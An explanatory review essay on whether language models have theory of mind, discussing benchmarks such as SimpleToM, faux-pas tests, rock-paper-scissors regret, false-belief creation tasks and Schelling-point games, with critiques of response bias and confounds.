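*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) asks language models three questions about each two-sentence story. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, and the second is whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould. For the third, the model is told that she paid and has to judge whether that was reasonable. Mary can't see into the can, so the right answers are that she is unaware, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable.

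The stories never state that the character is unaware of the problem, so a model has to infer this from the situation. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all approved. The annotators checked that the character would be unaware of the problem and that the chosen action made sense only if the character was unaware of it. The settings include supermarkets, second-hand sales, hospitals and locked phones.

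A later version of the study covers 21 models, five of which are shown in the table. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible share of stories on which each model got all three questions right, calculated using the earlier rule about overlap.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% | 0–15.3% |
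| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% | 0–24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% | 39.2–59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 36.9–65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% | 2.9–40.0% |

All five models nearly always said that Mary was unaware of the mould, but they often predicted that she would report it. Most of the models then said it was unreasonable for her to pay. Gu and colleagues say that people answer the three questions more consistently than the models do.

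The last three models, which are reasoning models, did better than GPT-4o on both of the harder questions. But GPT-5 did much worse than o1-preview, which came out almost a year earlier, so newer models have not steadily closed this gap. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Raising o1's reasoning effort changed its score from 58.8% to 60.2% on what the character will do, and from 32.5% to 33.3% on whether the character's behavior was reasonable.

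One of GPT-4o's answers shows that a model can reason step by step and still overlook what a character knows. In the story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. Asked to think step by step about what the neighbour will do, GPT-4o noted that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake and concluded that he would keep his distance and call animal control, without considering whether he knew about the snake.

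### Could the gap be a habit of answering?

The models could understand what Mary knows but still answer wrongly because of some habit in how they respond. The design of SimpleToM makes this hard to rule out. As Chung and colleagues point out, the right answer to the question about awareness is "No" in every story. The right answer to the question about reasonableness is always that the action was reasonable. A model that gave a negative answer whenever a story mentioned something bad would therefore score 100% on awareness and 0% on reasonableness. Claude 3 Opus came close to this pattern, with scores of 98.3% and 9.6%.

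A model with the opposite habit would get the opposite scores, and one of Chung and colleagues' models comes close. OpenJev-0.6B is a small decision model, which chooses among supplied options and gives each a probability instead of writing text. It got only 3.7% of the awareness questions right, but 83.5% of the action and reasonableness questions combined. In a separate sample, it got 69.5% of the action questions right. If it did about as well on the action questions here, it must have called the action reasonable around 97% of the time. It would be odd to conclude that the model is very good at applying beliefs it can't infer.

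The word "reasonable" is also ambiguous. Paying for mouldy crisps is reasonable given what Mary knows, but not given all the facts. A model that judges her action by all the facts may still be able to infer what she knows.

Neither objection explains the predictions of what Mary will do, because that question can't be answered yes or no and its meaning is clear. A model that expects her to report the mould may have a habit of choosing whichever action deals with the problem. But a model with this habit is answering from what the reader knows and ignoring what Mary knows, which is the mistake that theory of mind should prevent. So the defence works fairly well for the question about reasonableness, but not for the one about action.

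Gu and colleagues tried to close the gap by putting the awareness question and the model's own answer to it in the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy on actions rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on reasonableness rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. General advice to consider everyone's mental state had almost no effect. The models seem to have made the inference but not used it unless reminded.

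Chung and colleagues separated the reminder into parts. They used Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI, and 200 SimpleToM stories.

| Added to the prompt | Right about what the character will do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0% |
| The awareness question, with no answer | 80.5% |
| The question and Jev's own answer | 88.5% |
| The question and the opposite answer | 75.5% |
| The question and the answer "No", whatever Jev had said | 88.5% |

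Over half of the gain came from the question alone. The fixed "No" led to the same choice as Jev's own answer in all 200 stories, so the extra gain doesn't show that Jev was using an inference about the particular character. Jev did better than with no reminder even when the supplied answer was the opposite of its own, which usually meant telling it that the character was aware of the problem. This experiment tested only Jev, but the same doubt applies to Gu and colleagues' reminders, since their models also answered "No" nearly every time.

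Jev's choices also depended on how Chung and colleagues presented the options. They took 249 questions that Jev had previously answered correctly and attached a short explanation to each option. Jev got 96.4% right when asked again without explanations, but only 25.3% when the explanation supporting the right answer was next to a wrong answer and vice versa. Irrelevant filler text made no difference. The study's models always chose from a list, so it offers no comparison with open questions.

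### Telling a habit from a missing inference

Researchers can fix this as Kosinski did, by adding stories in which the character knows the truth. In a matching story, Mary opens the can and looks at the mouldy crisps before walking to the cashier. She is now aware of the mould and will probably report it, and it would be unreasonable for her to pay for the crisps without saying anything. The researcher then compares how often the model's answer is that Mary is aware in each kind of story. The figures below are invented.

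| | Says she is aware when she can't see the mould | Says she is aware when she has seen it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| Model B | 10% | 90% | 80 points |

On SimpleToM as it stands, model A would score 98% and model B 90%, even though model B's answer depends on what Mary has seen and model A's hardly does. Psychologists who study perception similarly distinguish sensitivity (how well someone tells two situations apart) from bias (a general leaning towards one answer).

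The researcher should calculate this difference separately for awareness, action and reasonableness. If it were 80 points for awareness but 5 for action, and the action score stayed about the same when the researcher swapped the answer options or let the model answer in its own words, that would be good evidence that the model infers what Mary knows but fails to use it. If the difference is large for all three questions but the model tends to call things unreasonable, the problem is bias.

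Changing the wording can also reveal a bias. A model that tends to answer "no" will say "no" both when asked whether Mary is aware of the mould and when asked whether she is unaware of it. Each answer may look plausible alone, but the two contradict each other. For the question about reasonableness, the researcher can add "given what Mary knew" to remove the ambiguity. The phrase is also a hint, so a fair test should include versions with and without it.

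### Containers and film screenings

Changing the setting is a more demanding test than changing the question. Muchovej and colleagues changed the setting to test whether GPT-4o applies the same principles in different situations, as their account of theory of mind requires.

In the first setting, Jason is in a room with a closed box beside him and a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one contains, and he likes apples, oranges or both. The question is which container he will open. There are nine combinations of contents, nine of beliefs and three of desires, which makes 243 versions.

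In the second setting, Jason is at a foreign film festival where he doesn't speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Both last two hours, and each is an action film, a romance or an action-romance. The early film corresponds to the box and the late one to the basket.

Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with those of a simple program that follows human-like rules. The program chooses the nearer or earlier option unless Jason thinks only the other one has something he likes. In an earlier draft, they report that GPT-4o's answers matched the program's on 87% of the container problems but only 60% of the film problems.

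The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the program chooses the box in 207 of the 243 versions, so a model that always answered "box" would agree with it 85% of the time. GPT-4o did not always answer "box", however. The draft also gives GPT-4o's agreement with several simpler programs, including one that always chooses the nearer option and one that ignores effort. If we assume that the program that ignores effort makes no choice when both options are equally attractive, we can use these figures to work out roughly where GPT-4o made its mistakes.

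| What Jason thinks | Versions | Right with containers | Right with films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the far or late option has something he likes | 36 | 34 | 36 |
| Only the near or early option has something he likes | 36 | 34 | 25 |
| Both do, or neither does, so only effort or waiting matters | 171 | 144 | 85 |
| All versions | 243 | 212 | 146 |

When Jason's beliefs and desires determined the answer, GPT-4o was right in 68 of 72 versions with containers and 61 of 72 with films. But when the only reason to prefer one option was to avoid waiting, it was right in only 85 of 171 versions with films, about what guessing would give. So GPT-4o seems to have allowed for the inconvenience of a walk and largely ignored that of a wait. A system that applied one set of principles to both settings should not do this, but the failure has more to do with how it treats inconvenience than with how it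 treats beliefs.

The settings also differ slightly. If Jason likes apples and dislikes oranges, he can take an apple from a box that holds both, but if he likes romance and dislikes action, he can't watch only the romantic scenes of an action-romance and may sensibly wait for a pure romance. This affects only 18 of the 243 versions, so it can't explain most of the mistakes. But people might also treat the two settings differently, so it would be useful to have their answers to both.

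### Comparing the settings directly

The comparison with the program measures accuracy by human-like rules. To measure agreement between the two settings, Muchovej and colleagues correlated the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to corresponding answers in each. They did this for its predictions of actions and for three tasks in which it was given Jason's actions and had to infer his beliefs, desires or both.

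| GPT-4o's task | Correlation between settings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Infer beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Infer desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Infer beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well between settings. The correlation for desires was 0.18, so knowing what GPT-4o inferred about Jason's taste in fruit hardly helps predict what it inferred about his taste in films.

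The low correlation for actions seems to come largely from GPT-4o's general tendency to choose the late film, and GPT-4o may not have been very confused about which versions were alike. According to the counts above, it chose the far container 63 times and the late film 133 times. Two sets of yes-or-no choices with such different totals can't correlate at more than about 0.5, even if GPT-4o chose the late film every time it had chosen the far container. This limit is only a guide, since Muchovej and colleagues correlated probabilities, not choices. Explaining the figure for desires in a similar way would require more detail about the answers.

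### Do the inferred beliefs lead back to the action?

GPT-4o might have one theory of people near boxes and another of people at film festivals, each consistent in itself. The third study by Muchovej and colleagues therefore tests consistency within a single setting. They took the belief or desire that GPT-4o had inferred from an action, gave it back to GPT-4o as a fact, and checked whether it predicted the original action.

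| What GPT-4o inferred | Containers | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Desires | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| Beliefs and desires together | 55.6% | 88.9% |

This test is lenient. The actions to explain are split evenly between the two options, so picking beliefs or desires at random would succeed about half the time. With containers, GPT-4o's inferences about desires were little better than random. Its inferences about beliefs were clearly better, but about one in five failed to lead back to the action they were supposed to explain. The last row is much less certain than the others because it rests on only 18 problems in each setting. GPT-4o got 10 right with containers and 16 with films.

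GPT-4o's answers were more consistent in the film setting, where they agreed less with the human-like program. Answers can therefore agree with each other without being accurate. The film answers may have reflected a slightly odd but fairly stable assumption that people at film festivals don't much mind waiting.

GPT-4o also failed the stricter test, based on Bayes' rule, in both settings. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but that is too strong for the films, where its inferences led back to the right action more than 80% of the time. Still, its predictions and inferences fall well short of the near-perfect agreement that a single theory would produce.

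All these results come from one version of GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Muchovej and colleagues tested no reasoning model. They expect other language models to perform similarly, because they think such models have trouble recovering causes from statistical patterns in text. They may be right, but the SimpleToM results give some reason for doubt. The reasoning model o1-preview correctly predicted what a character would do 84.1% of the time, compared with 49.5% for GPT-4o, although both nearly always correctly identified what the character was unaware of. A reasoning model might also take into account that waiting 90 minutes for a film is a drawback, which would be enough to avoid most of the mistakes GPT-4o made in the second setting.

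## Testing links to other kinds of social reasoning

Most of the tests so far have asked a model what a character in a story believes or will do. People also use their understanding of beliefs when they talk and deal with one another, so a model that represents beliefs should do better at several other tasks.

Suppose Nadia says "It's freezing in here" to Tom, who is sitting beside an open window. Tom can take this hint as a request because he realises she wants the window shut and expects him to see that. If he looks out at the pouring rain and says "Lovely weather", she can tell he is being ironic because he obviously doesn't believe it and knows she can see the rain too. A faux pas is a remark that hurts somebody because the speaker is unaware of something, so recognising one involves working out what the speaker didn't know. Cooperating often requires predicting a partner's choice, which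 depends on what the partner believes. If Tom wants to persuade Nadia that her letter is in his coat, it helps him to know where she thinks it is and what would change her mind.

### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers have offered three kinds of evidence that these abilities are linked in language models.

The most common evidence offered for a link between theory of mind and other social reasoning is high scores on several tasks, but these alone don't show whether the abilities are related. A model might do well on tests of false beliefs, irony and hints, as the claim predicts, even if those abilities are unrelated, just as a pupil can get top marks in both French and swimming.

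Researchers can test for a link between theory of mind and other kinds of social reasoning by checking whether scores on the two rise and fall together. They can compare models, to see whether those that do better on false beliefs also do better on irony. They can also compare items within one model, to see whether a model that gets a character's belief wrong in a particular story is also more likely to choose badly when it has to act on that belief in the same situation.

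The remaining kind of evidence is shared internal processing. To look for it, researchers find the parts of a model that respond most to stories about beliefs, switch them off, and check whether the model also gets worse at irony.

Either kind of link could still come from general ability, which needs separate controls. There is also little reason to expect a very close link, since false-belief scores and Strange Stories scores correlate at only 0.27 in undergraduates.

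### Five tests and three models

The best-known evidence from several tasks comes from *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, by Strachan and colleagues. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B five tests: false-belief stories, ironic remarks, hints, the Strange Stories and faux pas. Each model took each test 15 times in separate chats. About 50 people also took each test, 250 in total. The table compares the models with people.

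| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near the maximum, like people | Near the maximum, like people | Near the maximum, like people |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
| Strange Stories | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Much worse | Better |

The models could have been trained on the published tests, so Strachan and colleagues wrote new items for every test except irony, whose items were not publicly available. Only GPT-3.5 did significantly worse on the new items, and only on faux pas, where it had got almost none of the original items right. So the models probably hadn't memorised the answers, but they could still have learned a shortcut that works on the new false-belief stories, because these had the same structure as the old ones.

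GPT-4's impressive scores do not show that reasoning about false beliefs is linked to other kinds of social reasoning. All three models scored near the maximum on false-belief tests, so those scores could not predict which model would do well on other tests. Their scores on faux pas tests ranged from nearly zero to nearly perfect.

### Why GPT-4 failed to recognise faux pas

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no.

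GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both answered correctly that Jill would be hurt. But they usually answered that the story didn't give enough information to tell whether Lisa knew. Only 2 of 349 responses indicated that the speaker had known.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might have been unable to infer what Lisa knew. They might have identified the right answer as one of several possibilities, but been unable to choose between them. Or they might have inferred that Lisa probably didn't know, but avoided saying so without proof.

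To find out, the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 now answered every question correctly, and GPT-3.5 got most of them right. This is what the third explanation predicts, because a model that couldn't make the inference should still have failed, and one that couldn't decide should have called the two possibilities equally likely.

But "didn't know" was the right answer to every question, so a model that always attributed ignorance would also have scored 100%. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories, each with three endings. In one, Michael was an awkward schoolboy who wrote poetry but has since become confident and sociable. At a reunion he meets Amanda, an old classmate. She either says she hopes the awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't coming, asks where the bar is, or asks Michael whether he still writes poetry. The first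 remark suggests that she doesn't know who he is, and the last suggests that she does.

GPT-4's answers changed with the remark, as people's did. Compared with the neutral remark, the first kind made it more likely to answer that the speaker didn't know, and the last kind made it more likely to answer that she did. Its answers were also much less definite than people's, as the table shows.

| Share of "unsure" answers | Remark suggests ignorance | Neutral remark | Remark suggests knowledge |
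|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 47% | 19% |

LLaMA2-70B answered about the same way whether the remark was neutral or suggested knowledge. For every story, it also answered that somebody had made an offensive remark, even when Amanda had only asked about the bar. Its excellent score on the original test therefore seems to have come largely from a tendency to answer that people don't know things and have said something wrong.

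The raw scores made GPT-4 look bad at recognising what a speaker doesn't know and LLaMA2-70B look very good at it, but the follow-ups suggest roughly the opposite. A researcher who had correlated the original faux pas scores with the other tests would have found no link, even though the underlying abilities may be linked.

Planning, memory and the length of the interaction can't explain GPT-4's failure. The stories are a few sentences long, the model could see the whole story when it answered, and it had no actions to plan. Reluctance to commit fits the results much better. Strachan and colleagues suggest that this reluctance comes from training meant to stop models from making things up. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The models also date from 2023, and newer ones may be more or less cautious.

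### Comparing 48 models

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) look for both stronger kinds of evidence. They ask whether language models use some of the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with hints and irony.

One study tested 48 open models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions, all multiple choice. The models' average scores on the two kinds of questions correlated at 0.68. Treating the models as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.81, but the real uncertainty is larger because many of them are different versions or sizes of the same model.

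This correlation is much higher than those between similar tests in people. Some of the difference is expected, because the scores were averaged over so many questions and the models varied so much, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training).

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore checked whether theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language ability did. They measured language ability with a test of grammar and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. After they allowed for model size and type, theory-of-mind scores were the better predictor. This is a real test of the link, but not a very strict one. Their "small" group included every model up to 8 billion parameters, so its largest model was 16 times the size of its smallest, and the two basic language tests don't cover reasoning or general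 knowledge.

They also predicted that knowing whether a set of questions was about theory of mind or pragmatics wouldn't help predict a model's accuracy on it. The results matched this prediction, but they are weak evidence of a link between the two, because unrelated kinds of question can be equally hard on average. The estimate was also very imprecise.

### Switching off parts of a model

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for evidence about internal processing using a method from brain research. Neuroscientists find the regions involved in theory of mind by comparing a person's brain activity during false-belief stories with activity during similar stories that don't involve minds. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer outputs a long list of numbers. Each position in the list is called a unit, and researchers can record its activity much as they record activity in part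 of a brain.

The method has four steps:

1. Give the model stories that require reasoning about mental states, and control stories that don't. In one false-belief story, Mia moves Tom's keys from a bowl to a drawer while he is out running. In one control story, a printed bus timetable is out of date.
2. Record the activity of every unit just before the model answers, and find the units that respond differently to the two kinds of story.
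3. Set the most strongly responding units, at most 1% of the total, to zero, and test the model again on theory of mind and pragmatics.
4. Do the same with an equal number of units that hardly distinguished the stories, to see how much damage comes from switching off any units at all.

A false-belief story and its control, an outdated timetable, both involve information that is no longer correct, so comparing them should help to isolate reasoning about minds. In another set, based on economic games, the two versions tell the same story and differ only in the question. One question is what a player believes about an offer he has received, and the other is how much money he ends up with.

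Tsvilodub and colleagues used eight variations of this procedure on 20 models. On average, switching off the selected units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than switching off the comparison units did, as the idea of shared processing predicts.

The effect specific to the selected units is small, however. Switching them off lowered accuracy by 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatics on the study's statistical scale. These falls were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from switching off comparison units, which hardly distinguished the stories. About three-quarters of the fall therefore also occurred with the comparison units. For a model that gets around 60% of the questions right, the difference is about one and a half percentage points.

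Other results also weaken the case. Scores on the two language tests did not clearly fall, but the fall in pragmatics was not reliably larger than the change in language. Only the units found with false-belief stories and with economic games did more damage than their comparison units. Although stories about what speakers intend are the closest to pragmatics, the units found with them did not, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling.

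In selected models, switching off the selected units harmed entity tracking (keeping track of, for example, which object is in which box) about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. So some of the shared machinery may be a kind of memory for who and what is where. A model needs such a memory to follow false-belief stories, but also to do many tasks that have nothing to do with minds.

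The study describes its evidence for shared processing as suggestive, which seems right. The evidence makes it less likely that the two abilities are completely separate, at least in open models of this size, but it doesn't establish that what they share is a representation of beliefs.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

All of these tests ask the model to answer questions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken because they do only this. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Researchers normally assume that a person who can predict a partner's behaviour will also use the prediction, but this may not hold for a language model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models*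 (2026) calls the difference a gap between knowing and doing. SimpleToM found something similar when models identified what Mary was unaware of but mispredicted what she would do.

The simplest example is the game of rock, paper, scissors. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose the opponent plays rock in all 100 rounds. After a few rounds, a sensible player notices this and plays paper for the rest of the game. Riemer and colleagues measure how far a player falls short of this with its regret, the average number of points lost per round compared with the best possible play:

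regret per round = (1/*T*) × Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *r*\*ₜ is what the best strategy earns in round *t*, and *r*ₜ is what the player earns. Always playing paper earns 1 point per round. Choosing at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1.

The researchers asked each model to play and, separately, to predict the opponent's moves. They then calculated what its regret would have been if it had always played the move that beat its own prediction. A wrong prediction leads to a draw or a loss, which scores 1 or 2 points less than a win. A model that predicted 96.8% of moves correctly would have a regret of about 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048. The table shows the results against opponents that always repeat one move. The counting program keeps track of which moves have been played and which have scored well.

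| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |

LLaMA-2 70B predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but played hardly better than chance. It would have earned about 3 points in 100 rounds, whereas acting on its own predictions would have earned it about 95.

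There is little point in choosing evenly among the three moves against an opponent that has played rock fifty times in a row. One defence of even play is that it is the standard game-theoretic strategy, since no opponent can exploit it, but that is a reason to use it against an unknown or clever opponent.

Riemer and colleagues tested whether memory or the length of the game could explain the gap. They told LLaMA-3 70B its opponent's actual next move, so it had nothing to remember or predict. Its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the counting program, and fell to 0.15 when they emphasised maximising its reward. Removing the long record of earlier rounds, which should have helped if length were the problem, raised regret to 1.28, worse than playing at random. The model seems to have relied on what had worked in earlier rounds because it couldn't reliably work out which move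 wins. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other, removing the record helped a great deal, so length is a better explanation there.

The experiment with the known move also raises a problem for the test itself. A player who knows that the next move is rock doesn't need any theory of mind to win. The original game doesn't require attributing beliefs to an opponent that always plays rock either, and the best player was a program that only counts. The models therefore fail to turn predictions into actions, and this failure may have little to do with understanding minds. This isn't a problem under Riemer and colleagues' definition, because they define the ability by what it achieves and don't require a model of anybody's mental states. But on the usual definition of theory of mind, their results are weaker evidence than they first appear.

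They also tested a reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Against an opponent that repeated one move in rock, paper, scissors, its regret was 0.07, slightly better than the counting program. It predicted the opponent correctly just 64% of the time, so it played much better than its predictions would have allowed. Its results varied widely against opponents that responded to its own moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted 89% of such an opponent's moves, but its regret was 4.8 points per round, compared with 0.25 for the counting program. Poor planning could well explain this failure, because betraying such a partner gains points now but loses points in later rounds.

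### Giving somebody a belief

Persuasion is a harder test of action because the aim is to change what somebody believes. In conversation, a fluent argument might succeed even if the speaker has little idea what the listener thinks. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by requiring the model to change beliefs by controlling what people see instead of by arguing.

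The task reverses the Sally-Anne story by having the model create a character's false belief rather than read about it. For example, the goal might be for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and the laptop in reception, while she believes the laptop is in the break room. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. She doesn't see the last move, so she still thinks the laptop is in the break room.

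Slater and colleagues wrote 120 goals and set each in five places, including a hospital and a hotel, which gave 600 tasks. Of these, 440 involved a false belief. Some required several beliefs at once, or a belief about another person's belief. The researchers tested six models and 40 people recruited online, who each did 15 tasks. The table shows how often the models and the people succeeded. The figures for true beliefs are calculated from the variances in the study.

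| | True beliefs | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% |
| People | 89% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 clearly did better than people at creating false beliefs. However, the people moved pictures around a screen while the models gave written commands, and people might have scored differently with more practice or better pay. In a pilot, people did unexpectedly badly on a text version like the one the models used. The researchers also included only people who had first passed two simple false-belief tasks.

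Slater and colleagues also report that the models' success rates varied more between places than people's did. The evidence for this is weak for GPT-5. Its success rate on false-belief tasks had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points between places, and chance alone could produce up to about that much variation with 88 such tasks in each place.

The two Haiku models created true beliefs about as often as GPT-5, so they could use the commands and carry out at least simple plans. But they almost never created a false belief, which requires hiding something from somebody. Perhaps they succeeded with true beliefs by doing everything in front of everyone.

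Planning could still explain part of the difference, since hiding an event usually takes extra steps. It also seems to explain part of the overall difficulty. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, each further belief added to a false-belief goal cut the odds of success by more than half. As with Leila's folders, a useful control would replace the character with a camera. The model would have to leave the laptop in reception, with the camera's last picture of it showing it in the break room. This takes the same moves as giving Olivia the matching false belief, so if a model could do the first but not the second, planning would not explain the failure. Memory is a less likely explanation, because the models could see a record of their own actions.

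### Do failures on questions predict failures in action?

Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions, which allows scores to be compared item by item. A model passed a story only if it answered all the questions correctly. The next table shows how often each of the stronger models created the required false belief when it had passed the matching story and when it had not.

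| | Success in action where all answers were right | Success in action where an answer was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 31% | 21 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 23% | 13 points |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 73% | 9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 38% | 31% | 7 points |

The link is positive in all four models, as the claim predicts, but it is weak. The study concludes that wrong answers help predict failed actions for three of the models but not for GPT-5, using a measure that adjusts for how often each model fails overall. In percentage points, without that adjustment, the link for GPT-5 is not unusual, and the link for Claude Opus 4.1 is weak enough that it could be due to chance.

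GPT-5 is also unusual because it failed the questions but succeeded in action on 74 tasks, more than the 62 on which it did the reverse. This may be because a model acting in the scene can choose a simple sequence of events, while a model answering questions has to follow the story's sequence, which would demand more memory. Each model also attempted each version only once, and random mistakes in single attempts would make even a strong link look weaker.

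### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests cooperation with a game that requires almost no planning or memory. The game uses Schelling points. A Schelling point is an option that people who can't communicate choose because each expects the other to choose it. For example, two strangers who have to meet in Paris without arranging a place might both go to the Eiffel Tower.

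In the game, two copies of the same model each play a character, such as a tailor and a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win if they choose the same one. What they should choose depends on who knows what:

| What the players know | Intended choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | The word fits both jobs |
| The tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has only one job to go on, and the tailor can allow for this |
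| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | Any other word relies on a job that the other player doesn't know about |

The instructions also state who knows what, including what each player knows about the other's knowledge. Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten such scenarios with three ways of prompting, for a total of 90 games per model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the intended word nearly every time in the first two situations. In the third, it did poorly unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models chose the intended word in only about 20–30% of games when one player knew more than the other. When neither player knew the other's job, most chose it in 10–30% of games with that prompt and almost never without it. Two players picking at random would agree on the intended word in 1 game out of 16, or about 6%. Each combination of situation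 and prompt had ten games, so a score of 30% is three games, and small differences between models mean very little.

The players' written reasoning often confused what one player knew with what both knew. When neither knew the other's job, their usual mistake was to choose the word for their own job, as if the other player could guess it. In other games, the models correctly described what each player knew but still failed to coordinate, which again suggests a gap between prediction and action.

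The game lasts one turn and all the information is in a short prompt, so memory and interaction length can't explain these failures. The game also doesn't require a sequence of actions, though a player does have to use what the other player knows to predict what they will choose. The failures are therefore better evidence of trouble reasoning about what others know than losing at a 100-round game is.

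These results don't directly show that the link is missing, because Rocca and colleagues didn't also test the same models on false-belief stories. Nearly all the models that did badly were small, and they may also do worse on those stories. Gemini 3.1 Pro had some advantages too. It wrote the scenarios, so its associations between jobs and words would naturally match the intended ones, and it judged every player's reasoning, including its own.

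There is no human comparison either, and people might not always choose the intended word. For example, a tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" on the list could guess that the other player is a surgeon. If the surgeon made a similar guess, both might sensibly choose "stitches". Rocca and colleagues plan to run the game with pairs of people, whose choices would show whether "bicycle" is the obvious answer.

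## Ruling out word statistics and general ability

A model could score well on false-belief stories, hints and irony without having theory of mind as a distinct ability, for at least two reasons. It may have learned which words usually go with which answers, or it may be better than other models at almost everything, including tests of social reasoning.

### What each account predicts

All language models learn from the statistics of text. If one of them has a theory of mind, it most likely acquired it that way, so the fact that a model learned from word statistics doesn't tell us whether it has one. The rival account makes a narrower claim, that the model gets its answer from features of the wording without working out what anybody believes. Stories in which someone leaves and an object is moved tend to continue with that person looking in the old place, and a model could learn this the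 same way it learns that "salt and" tends to continue with "pepper".

If a model relies on word statistics, its answers should change with wording that doesn't affect what the character has seen or been told. A cue about one person should also affect answers about another. Suppose Nadia goes out and Tom moves the letter out of the drawer. The mention of her leaving should make the model more likely to say "the drawer", even when the question is where Tom thinks the letter is. It shouldn't have this effect on a model that works out each person's beliefs, because Tom moved the letter himself.

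True-belief controls rule out the crudest associations, but a model could still have learned one set of answers for "while she was away" and another for "she watched". Animal researchers face the same problem, since an animal that seems to know what a rival can see may only be reacting to the rival's open eyes. The philosopher Marta Halina recommends varying the cue. If the animal treats closed eyes, a turned head and an opaque barrier alike, it is grouping together situations that have little in common except that the rival can't see. A story could likewise have Nadia asleep, blindfolded or facing the window while Tom moves the letter. A model would need a separate association for each version unless it had learned a general principle about seeing and believing.

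The general-ability account predicts that false-belief scores will rise about as steeply with algebra scores as with irony scores. It also predicts that, among models of equal general ability, false-belief scores won't help predict how well a model understands irony. If theory of mind is a separate ability, false-belief and irony scores should still be somewhat correlated among these models. Under the general-ability account, a very capable model might still attribute beliefs by general reasoning, but its false-belief score wouldn't measure anything specifically social.

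### GPT-3 and people on the same passages

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) investigated how much of people's success on false-belief stories could come from exposure to language alone. They gave the same passages to people and to davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that solved 5% of Kosinski's tasks. In one passage, Sean puts his book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket. Anna then moves the book to the basket, either while Sean watches or while he is in the kitchen. The sweater is included so that the passage can mention the basket as often as the box. Rivière and colleagues later reused this set of 192 passages.

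For each passage, they compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two places as the next word:

log-odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

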